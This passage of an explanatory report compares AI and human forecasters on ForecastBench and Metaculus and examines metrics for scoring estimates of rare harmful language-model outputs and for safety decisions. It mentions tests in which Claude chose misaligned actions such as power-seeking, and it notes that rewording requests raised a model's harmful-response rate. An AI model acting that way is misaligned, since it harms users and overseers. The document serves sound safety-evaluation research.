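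Dominus worked through the superforecasters' scores on market questions. Subtracting the market's Brier score of 0.1003 from their raw score of 0.0830 gave an adjusted score of −0.0173. Adding the August 2026 constant of 0.0769 gave 0.0596, which corresponds to an index of 75.6. The index had been 80.3 in April and fell because the constant rose by 37%, though the superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed.

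The square root also shrinks the gaps between forecasters' index values when the constant rises. The superforecasters' lead over the market price fell from 3.99 index points to 3.34, although their adjusted score was the same. Anyone tracking progress over time should therefore use the adjusted Brier scores or compare index values from a single date.

### The announcement of parity

AI systems reached the superforecasters' level sooner than either trend line suggested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard with only dataset questions, 17 submissions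 ranked above the superforecasters.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested the assumption that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they are also consistent with a modest gap in either direction. The superforecaster data are also limited. By August, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and the overall score gives those the same total weight as 521 dataset questions.

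Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised several objections the same month:

- The human baseline comes from one round in July 2024, and AI systems have kept improving since.
- Those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and update often, and research shows that teams beat individuals.
- Some "market questions" are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.
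- AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

None of these objections concerns the Brier score itself. The institute had listed the first as a caveat and planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Good Judgment replied that another round like the last would only postpone the problem.

There is good evidence for the copying objection, at least for simpler systems. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions without the market price in the prompt and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. (That is a hard standard, since the difficulty adjustment uses the price on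 the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompts.)

Murphy's results support the same conclusion. On 400 questions from fall 2025, an earlier Cassi system scored 82.0 on the market half, while a baseline that returned the market price scored 81.5. The difference wasn't significant, although Murphy's own system did beat the baseline.

But the superforecasters had the market prices too, and some cited them in their explanations. Cassi's May 2026 system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market convincingly, with index values of 76.6 and 75.6, so the leading AI system probably does more than copy the market prices.

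Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison on US interest rates. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut. Compared with a forecast of 92%, saying 100% improved the Brier score by 0.006 and the log penalty by 0.08. If the Fed hadn't cut, the 100% forecast would have had a Brier score of 1 instead of 0.85, and an infinite log penalty instead of 2.5. We can't tell from one meeting whether certainty was good forecasting or a lucky risk. A later section covers the problems with judging forecasters only on events that happened.

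### The Metaculus contest

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between AI bots and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

The contest uses a log score. Murphy gives the formula for Metaculus's peer score, which compares a forecaster with the geometric mean of the others. With two teams and a yes-or-no question, it becomes

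head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are the ones assigned to the outcome that occurred, and Metaculus uses the forecasts in place when the question closes. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

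| Season | Bots' average head-to-head score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*Not So Fast* quotes Metaculus as saying that Pros led the bots in every contest "by a large margin". That fairly describes most contests up to mid-2025, but not the two in 2026. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the 95% interval around the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

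The spring contest also shows that the way scores are summarized can change the conclusion, even under a single scoring rule. The Pro team had the better score on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but its average lead was tiny because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If Metaculus had counted wins instead of averaging scores, the Pro team's advantage would have looked much larger.

The comparison between individual forecasters also depends on whether their scores are summed or averaged. Metaculus reported that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring. It ranked forecasters by the sum of their scores, which rewards answering more questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th by sum because it had answered only 71 questions, but its average was higher than those of six Pros. By average score, at most four Pros beat every bot. Metaculus has a good reason to use sums, since a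 high average on a few questions may be luck, and the interval around this bot's average was wide, from 11 to 35. In summer, four Pros beat every bot even by sum.

### Why the headlines differ

On both ForecastBench and Metaculus, the difference between the best AI systems and the humans was too small to distinguish from chance, although the reported findings, "parity" and "Pros beat bots," sound like opposites. Several outside observers now read the evidence as showing that AI systems are roughly equal to humans or better. De Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

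The contests differ in many ways besides the score:

| | ForecastBench | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Difficulty-adjusted Brier, shown as an index | Log score relative to the other team |
| Questions | Yes-or-no only, half of them about data series | Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric |
| Human side | Median of superforecasters who worked largely alone in 2024 | Combined forecast of ten Pros in the same season |
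| AI side | Individual systems | Combined forecast of the top ten bots |
| Same questions for both sides | No | Yes |
| Human or market forecasts visible to AI | Market prices on market questions | Pro forecasts hidden |

Only the first row is about the metric. It explains why a gap of one index point isn't comparable to a gap of one Metaculus point, and why ForecastBench's index can drift. The need for a difficulty adjustment, however, comes from the lack of shared questions.

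The other rows can change the result a good deal. In the spring contest, the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. Limiting the contest to yes-or-no questions, as ForecastBench does, would have favored the Pros slightly more, although these samples are small. The choice of team matters even more. In summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

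Isolating the effect of the metric would require rescoring each contest's forecasts with the other contest's rule. A single confident mistake could make a large difference. Suppose that on one of 99 questions, the bots gave a 0.1% probability to the outcome that occurred and the Pros gave it 10%. That question would lower the bots' average head-to-head score by 4.7 points, about 18 times their gap with the Pros in summer 2026. It would raise their average Brier score by only 0.0019 relative to the Pros', about a ninth of the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench in early 2026.

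## Scoring estimates of how often a model fails dangerously

An evaluator can sometimes run an AI model billions of times to measure how often it fails, then score estimates against that rate instead of a single outcome.

A model's worst failures may be very rare, but they can still happen when the model is heavily used. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a harmful response with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 10,000 messages would have a 99% chance of missing it.

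Small tests can also miss failures that are less rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each giving harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

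Ordinary sampling takes too many samples to be a practical way to measure the rarest failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if a failure is much rarer than one in n, a test of n samples will nearly always find none. The observed rate is then zero whether the true chance is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Several teams have therefore built estimators that need far fewer samples, and they check these estimators on failures just common enough to measure by brute-force sampling.

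### The Itakura–Saito loss

The Brier and log scores barely react to errors this close to zero, so Wu and Hilton used a loss that came up earlier as an alternative to squared error, one that depends only on ratios. With x for the estimated probability and y for the true one, it is

Itakura–Saito loss = y/x − ln(y/x) − 1

If the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is one in ten million, y/x is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. The table compares this loss with two alternatives.

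| Estimate, when the truth is 1 in 1,000,000 | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error | Squared log error (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | infinite | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | infinite |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 21.2 |
| 10 times too low | 6.70 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.3 |
| 10 times too high | 1.40 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.3 |
| 100 times too high | 3.62 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 21.2 |

Squared error is close to zero in every row, like the Brier score for a rare event. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, a tenfold miss gets the same loss whether the failure is common or rare. For large misses, this loss grows in proportion to the factor by which the estimate is off if the estimate is too low, but only with the logarithm of that factor if it is too high.

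Squared log error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally when they are off by the same factor, but it isn't proper. Suppose an estimator considers it equally likely that the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The chance of a failure on the next query is the average of the two, about 5 in a million, and reporting that number minimizes expected Itakura–Saito loss. To minimize expected squared log error, the estimator would have to report 1 in a million, which implies 10 failures over ten million queries instead of about 50.

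### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton tested three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model picked one particular token as the most likely continuation of a random input. The inputs came from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words, with each token drawn independently.

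They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each source to find the true probabilities. They usually picked 256 target tokens per source, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With ordinary sampling, a one-in-a-million event has a 6% chance of appearing at least once in that many runs.

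Two of the estimators, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling. They search for inputs that trigger the target token, draw them more often than they would normally occur, and correct for the extra frequency. If an input is drawn 1,000 times as often as normal, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. ITGIS adjusts each position in the input separately, while MHIS changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that together trigger the target.

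A third estimator, QLD, uses the model's internal activations instead. It splits each of 65,536 recorded activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial samples. The estimate is the share of these samples that would produce the target token. The method works well only if the two parts are independent, and being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that. A simpler method, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

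| Average Itakura–Saito loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS (input search) | 1.55 | **1.65** | **1.48** |
| ITGIS (input search) | **1.37** | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD (recombined activations) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD (bell curve) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant answer | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both input-search methods beat QLD on all three models. When Wu and Hilton rescored the estimates with squared log error, the five estimators kept the same order on every model. The input-search methods were still imprecise. On the four-layer model, the squared log error of MHIS corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the best constant.

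### The adjustment for zero estimates

These scores don't describe the raw estimates. Many estimates were exactly zero, usually because the search had found no input that triggered the token, and a single zero makes the average Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every estimate before scoring it:

adjusted estimate = a × (estimate)^c + b

They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method and input source. To limit overfitting, they scored each token with a formula fitted to the other tokens. An estimate of zero becomes b, while larger estimates barely notice the addition. (GLD had its own fitted formula.)

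The adjustment affects much more than the zeros. If a method's estimates are always ten times too high, setting a to 0.1 removes the error completely. If its estimates are useless, setting a to zero replaces them with the best constant, so no method can do much worse than the bottom row of the table. The fit had already removed most of the bias that a lopsided loss would penalize, which may be why the ranking was the same with a lopsided loss as with a symmetric one.

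Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the adjustment needs the true probabilities, which the methods are supposed to estimate. Any evaluation needs the true probabilities to calculate a score, but this one also uses them to correct the estimates before scoring. A developer estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure before release couldn't make that correction.

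### The shifted-power loss

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero:

loss = y^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − y) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from y to x

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth. It gives more weight to small values of t, so it penalizes errors toward zero more heavily. The evaluator chooses three settings.

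**Asymmetry (α)** controls how much more heavily the score penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. The table shows the penalty for tenfold misses when the other two settings are zero. At α = 2, the result is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

| α | 10 times too low | 10 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 |

When the **rarity parameter (γ)** is 0, the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare failures, but when γ is 1, it counts ten times as much for a failure that is ten times rarer.

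The **floor (ε)** is a tiny number that keeps the loss finite. At α = 2 and γ = 0, it has the same effect as adding ε to both the estimate and the true probability before calculating the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu used ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ for that setting. An estimate of zero then has a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 30 million if it is one in 100,000.

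The integral is proper on its own, but the factor in front of it depends on the true probability. The full loss, which they describe as proper, can therefore have the same problem as squared log error. With α = 1.5, γ = 0 and ε = 0, the estimator torn between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million again does best by reporting 1 in a million. An estimator that knows the true probability still scores best by reporting it, but that is also the case under squared log error. The factor disappears when γ = α − 2, as in the Itakura–Saito loss and the setting of α = 4 and γ = 2 that Parulekar and Liu tried for audits of catastrophic risk.

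### The ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu also built a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal activations, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of those, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. About 23 stages at 40% each give a probability of roughly one in a billion.

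They compared it with QLD and the two input-search methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, without adjusting any estimates. The table shows average losses with γ = 0.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | **17.3** | **50.8** | **27.6** | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | **7.9** | **2,017** | **857** |
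| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

GA-AMLS ranks first on average when penalties are symmetric, although Parulekar and Liu call the two-layer result a tie. QLD ranks first when the loss penalizes underestimates more. The individual results show the same reversal. GA-AMLS beats QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input source at α = 1.5 and in none at α = 2. The ranking also reverses between squared log error and the ordinary Itakura–Saito loss, so the reversal isn't specific to the new formula.

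QLD scores best at α = 2 because it consistently overestimates, especially for the rarest events. GA-AMLS is less biased overall, but some of its estimates are thousands of times too low, and those dominate its average.

QLD does best under the lopsided loss, but it isn't accurate. Its loss at α = 2 was between 3 and 6.2 in 16 of the 24 combinations, and a method that overestimated every probability 400-fold would have a loss of about 5. A method that underestimated 99 probabilities by a factor of 2 and one by a factor of 1,000 would average about 10, so it would rank below the method that was always 400 times too high. Whether that ranking makes sense depends on how harmful an underestimate would be for the decision at hand.

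### How input search fares without the adjustment

With raw estimates, the input-search methods lose to QLD on every model instead of beating it on every model, mainly because of estimates of zero. At α = 2, a single estimate of zero for a one-in-100,000 event adds about 15,000 to the average over the one-layer model's 2,048 events.

Their losses therefore depend heavily on the floor. When Parulekar and Liu varied the floor, ε, over four orders of magnitude, the losses of both search methods fell steeply as it rose, and at the largest values their position relative to the other methods changed. The result of the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD stayed the same over almost the whole range. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the QLD code that had worsened its results, so the missing adjustment isn't the only difference between the two studies.

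Wu and Hilton's ranking shows which estimates carry the most information for someone who has known cases to calibrate against, while Parulekar and Liu's is closer to showing how the estimates would perform for someone without such cases. A possible compromise is to fit the adjustment on failures with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which ordinary sampling can measure. Both teams already used events in that range to tune their methods. But QLD's overestimates grow as events get rarer, so an adjustment fitted on the more common ones might be too small.

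### Noise in the true probabilities

Even 4.3 billion samples are too few to measure the probabilities of the rarest events precisely. A one-in-a-billion event should occur about four times, which gives the measured probability a relative standard error of about 48%. For a one-in-100-million event, the relative standard error is about 15%.

That is small compared with the estimators' own errors, but it can affect close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the events with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. Its advantage was concentrated among the rarer events, and QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models among events that had occurred at least 2,000 times. Raising γ puts the most weight on the events whose true probabilities are least certain, but GA-AMLS kept its lead at α = 1.5 with γ at 1 or 2 even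 without the noisiest events.

### Zeros in tests of larger models

Zeros also arise in studies of larger models. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful response to a given request by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the samples to match the original model. Their estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

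They scored estimates by log-ratio error. An estimate of zero also makes this error infinite, so they raised any estimate below one in a million to that value. A zero therefore counts as a miss of two orders of magnitude when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. With a minimum of one in 100 million, it would count as a miss of four. They also left out requests that had produced no harmful response in 10,000 tries, so an estimator could give such a request a 1% chance of a harmful answer, which is almost certainly far too high, without hurting its score.

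Liu and colleagues used percentage error, which stays finite when an estimate is zero but favors such estimates. For one category of harmful request, the true rate was 0.25%. One method returned zero every time and had an error of 100%. Another averaged 0.57%, 2.3 times the true rate, and had an error of 129%. The Itakura–Saito loss would be infinite for the first method and about 0.26 for the second.

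Averaging several runs before scoring can hide zeros. Liu and colleagues tested a deliberately uninformed version of their method on an event with a chance of about 1 in 80,000. This version returned zero in 91% of runs, but the few nonzero estimates were so large that the average was only 73% too high. Someone who ran it once would very likely have concluded that the event never happens. Reporting the share of runs that return zero, as they did, exposes the problem.

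### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be among far more queries than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among as many as 90,000. The method works like this:

1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model responds in the harmful way.
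2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the larger number of queries and convert the score back to a probability.

The paper compared this "tail method" with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The main test gave requests for dangerous information to 2024 versions of Claude and their base models. In most of this test, the harmful response was one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate.

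The average absolute log-ratio error was 1.7 for the tail method and 2.4 for the bell curve, which correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because the probabilities themselves were so small.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

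The tail method also underestimated less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues note that underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security. The bell curve did even worse when they forecast how often queries would exceed a given level of risk, with an average error of 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.8 for the tail method.

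In a second experiment, the best forecasting method depended on the error metric. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. The table shows the results for forecasts based on groups of ten questions.

| | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size of log-ratio error | **0.104** | 0.136 |
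| Mean absolute error | 0.073 | **0.056** |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 21.5% | 80.3% |

The probabilities were larger here, so both methods were much closer to the truth. The bell curve had the lower absolute error even though four in five of its forecasts were too low, which neither error metric shows.

These forecasts assume that the queries a model receives after release resemble the test queries. Real attackers adapt to the model, and Jones and colleagues didn't test that.

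### Tiny models or less rare failures

No study in this group checks one-in-a-billion estimates on a realistic model. Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, could measure such probabilities because their models had at most four layers and the failure was a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the serious risks involve long outputs or actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu say it is untested whether their estimators would show the same biases at modern scale.

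Angell and colleagues used real requests and full responses from models with up to about 14 billion parameters, but their brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, too few to confirm a probability much below 1 in 10,000. They also relied on another language model to decide which responses were harmful. Even a small share of mistakes in those decisions could be much larger than a very low true rate, as can happen when the outcomes of yes-or-no questions are recorded wrongly.

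Even an accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to slightly different requests. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around safeguards. For one request, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

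## Fitting the metric to a safety decision

QLD, which tends to overestimate rare failures, ranked above GA-AMLS when underestimates cost more and below it when errors in both directions cost the same. Nobody can say which ranking to use without knowing what the estimates are for. An evaluator can therefore start from the decision and work back to the metric:

1. Name the decision, such as how many hospital beds to prepare or whether to release a model.
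2. Write down what an error costs in each direction.
3. Decide whether the cost grows with the difference between estimate and truth or with their ratio.
4. Derive the metric from those costs.
5. Fix the metric, and tell the forecasters, before anyone sees results.
6. Check whether the conclusion survives a second defensible metric.

For the fourth step, *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method. The evaluator specifies the loss from taking each action under each outcome, finds the action that would minimize the expected loss if the forecast were right, and scores the forecast by the loss that this action leads to once the outcome is known. Any score built this way is proper.

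### From costs to a number

Suppose a city is planning hospital beds for an outbreak, and each bed too few costs nine times as much as each bed too many. Adding a bed to the plan saves nine units of cost if demand exceeds the plan and wastes one unit if it doesn't. The extra bed is worth adding as long as

9 × P(demand is above the plan) > 1 × P(demand is at or below the plan)

The two sides become equal when there is a 90% chance that the plan is enough. The best report is therefore the 90% quantile, or 90th percentile. In general,

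best quantile level = cost per unit too low / (cost per unit too low + cost per unit too high)

The matching metric is the pinball loss at that level. For the lognormal belief used earlier (median 1,000, standard deviation 1.5 in natural-log units), the 90% quantile is 1,000 × e^(1.28 × 1.5), or about 6,840.

| Report | What it is | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Median | 21,700 |
| 3,080 | Mean | 16,800 |
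| 6,840 | 90% quantile | **15,000** |
| 20,000 | 97.7% quantile | 21,900 |

The costs can sometimes come directly from a budget. If each unit of a resource costs C to buy and each unit of unmet need costs L, Gerding and colleagues give the quantile level as 1 − C/L. If a bed costs $1,000 and prevents a $10,000 loss when someone needs it, the level is again 90%.

### Difference or ratio?

An evaluator can also apply the nine-to-one penalty to the logarithms of the estimate and the outcome. Gneiting shows that the pinball loss stays consistent for the same quantile after any increasing transformation of both. The best report is still 6,840, but the ranking of forecasters can change. If one forecaster says 100 when the truth is 1,000, and another says 990,000 when the truth is 1,000,000, the first has the smaller loss in raw units (8,100 against 90,000). On a log scale, the first forecaster's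 loss is about 230 times the second's.

Differences suit beds and dollars. Ratios suit a number that someone will multiply by other numbers.

People who can't quantify the harm from errors can still say which errors they would rather have. Taggart describes how a team at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology did this for forecasts of daily maximum temperature. It preferred five errors of 1 °C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C. It also preferred an error of 9 °C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8 °C and 4 °C, because an 8 °C error would damage the bureau's reputation about as much as a 9 °C one.

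| Errors | Mean Huber loss | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1 °C (preferred) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four of zero and one of 4 °C | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| One of 9 °C and one of zero (preferred) | 11.25 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| One of 8 °C and one of 4 °C | 13.5 | 6.0 | 40.0 |

Absolute error violates the first preference and squared error violates the second, so the bureau chose Huber loss, which satisfies both. Huber loss is half the squared error for misses of up to 3 °C and rises by 3 for each degree beyond that. An evaluator of AI dose calculations could ask pharmacists to compare similar pairs of errors.

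### Warnings and scarce supplies

Many safety decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to issue a warning. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) penalizes a miss by α and a false alarm by 1 − α. A forecaster does best under this score by warning whenever the probability of the event exceeds 1 − α. If a miss carries a penalty nine times as large as a false alarm, α is 0.9 and the threshold is 10%.

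The score extends to several levels of warning. In the paper's example, a marine service issues warnings for winds above 25, 34 and 48 knots, with α = 0.7 and double weight on the highest threshold. The penalty for issuing no warning before a storm is 0.7 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 2.8, and the penalty for issuing a storm warning before calm weather is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

A shortage leads to a very different metric. Gerding and colleagues imagined dividing 15,000 units of medical supplies among US states according to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. The best plan gives every state the same forecast probability of having enough. Their allocation score measures the unmet need that perfect foresight could have prevented.

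For January 3, 2022, the model JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best weighted interval score of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. CU-select had the best allocation score although its forecasts were generally too low. It better predicted which states would need more than others, which is all that matters when the total is fixed. Doubling every number in a forecast can leave the allocation and its score unchanged.

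The two rankings were broadly similar when averaged over 13 weeks. But the allocation score also allows a comparison with a plan that uses no forecast and divides the supplies in proportion to population. Only the ensemble of all the teams' models did better than that plan.

### Why the metric has to come first

An evaluator who picks a metric after seeing the results can pick one that makes a preferred forecaster win. Forecasters also need to know the metric in advance if it requires information they would not normally report. The teams in the COVID-19 study had submitted 23 quantiles for another purpose, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution themselves. They show that this makes the score improper when applied afterward, though it would have been proper if announced in advance. They suggest that future organizers explain the score and collect the allocations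 directly.

With some standard scores, a forecaster can't know in advance how large the penalty for an error will be. Taggart and colleagues cite the bureau's annual targets for fire weather warnings, which were to catch at least 70% of events and keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. Late in the year, a forecaster who had comfortably met the first target but was missing the second would do best to warn only when a fire weather event was nearly certain. Under the Gerrity score, a forecaster does best to warn of a yes-or-no event whenever its probability is above its average frequency. For an event that happens 1% of the time, that would mean many false alarms.

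### Judging forecasters only on disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why asking who predicted a disaster is a bad way to find good forecasters. In its simulation, outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knows everything that can be known about each case in advance, the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's predictions.

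| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.64** | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | **1.16** |

Extreme outcomes are partly bad luck that nobody could foresee. When the outcome is 2.1, the perfect forecast averages 0.7, a miss of 1.4, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.2, a miss of 1.1, so the extremist ranks higher. The same reversal happens when the forecasters give whole distributions and the evaluator uses CRPS or the log score. It doesn't happen when outcomes are highly predictable, but disasters are seldom that predictable.

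Judging forecasts only after extreme events can have serious consequences. An Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison in 2012 after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, and they were acquitted only in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out. Comparing forecasts of AI risk only across incidents that made the news would also favor whoever always predicts the worst.

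Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. An evaluator can take every case in which a forecaster gave at least a 10% chance of disaster and count how often a disaster followed.

### Scores weighted toward extreme values

Evaluators who care most about extremes might want to multiply each score by a weight that is larger for extreme outcomes. That makes the score improper, because forecasters then do best by multiplying their own probabilities by the same weight. A proper alternative puts the weight inside CRPS:

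weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) × (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

If w is 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it, only the part of the forecast above the threshold counts. But every case is scored, including those where nothing extreme happened, so a false prediction of disaster still worsens the score. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster again scored best, at 0.018, and the extremist scored much worse, at 0.575. The unconditional forecaster scored 0.019, however, so knowing about the individual case barely improved the score.

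Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) found in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true forecast. They also found that rankings can change with the threshold, which tempts forecasters to show only the thresholds that suit them.

Ordinary CRPS also handles extremes poorly. In an example from Taillardat and colleagues, the true 99% quantile is 5.8. By their formula, the correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.58, compared with 0.79 for a forecast that puts the quantile at 15.1 and 0.68 for one that puts it at 2.6. They treat the two wrong forecasts as practically tied. For a safety decision, the result may be worse than a tie, because the forecast that understates the danger gets the better score of the two.

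Weighting may not even help identify the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct bell curve with a rival that had heavier tails. When the weighting focused on the far tail, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests based on weighted scores. When one of two forecasts is correct, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the data, and the difference in total log score is the logarithm of that ratio. A weighted score that ignores the ordinary cases loses some of this evidence.

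In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) defend weighted scores. Suppose a forecast is right except for a 1-in-100,000 chance of drawing from a much heavier tail. With 1,000 data points, there is only a 1% chance that even one came from the heavier tail, so no score could reliably detect the difference. They argue that this limit applies to ordinary values as well as extreme ones. They also say that the people who use the forecasts, not the forecasters, should choose the weight. That seems right, and fixing the threshold in advance as well would prevent anyone from picking one that favors a particular forecast, but neither step makes up for the lack of data.

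### What established safety fields do

US regulators require a safety zone around facilities that store liquefied natural gas, and companies use computer models to predict how far a leak would spread. A common test of such models is the factor-of-two criterion, which requires at least half of the predictions to be between half and twice the measured value. The same model often covers both flammable and toxic gases. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, uses one such model, called DRIFT.

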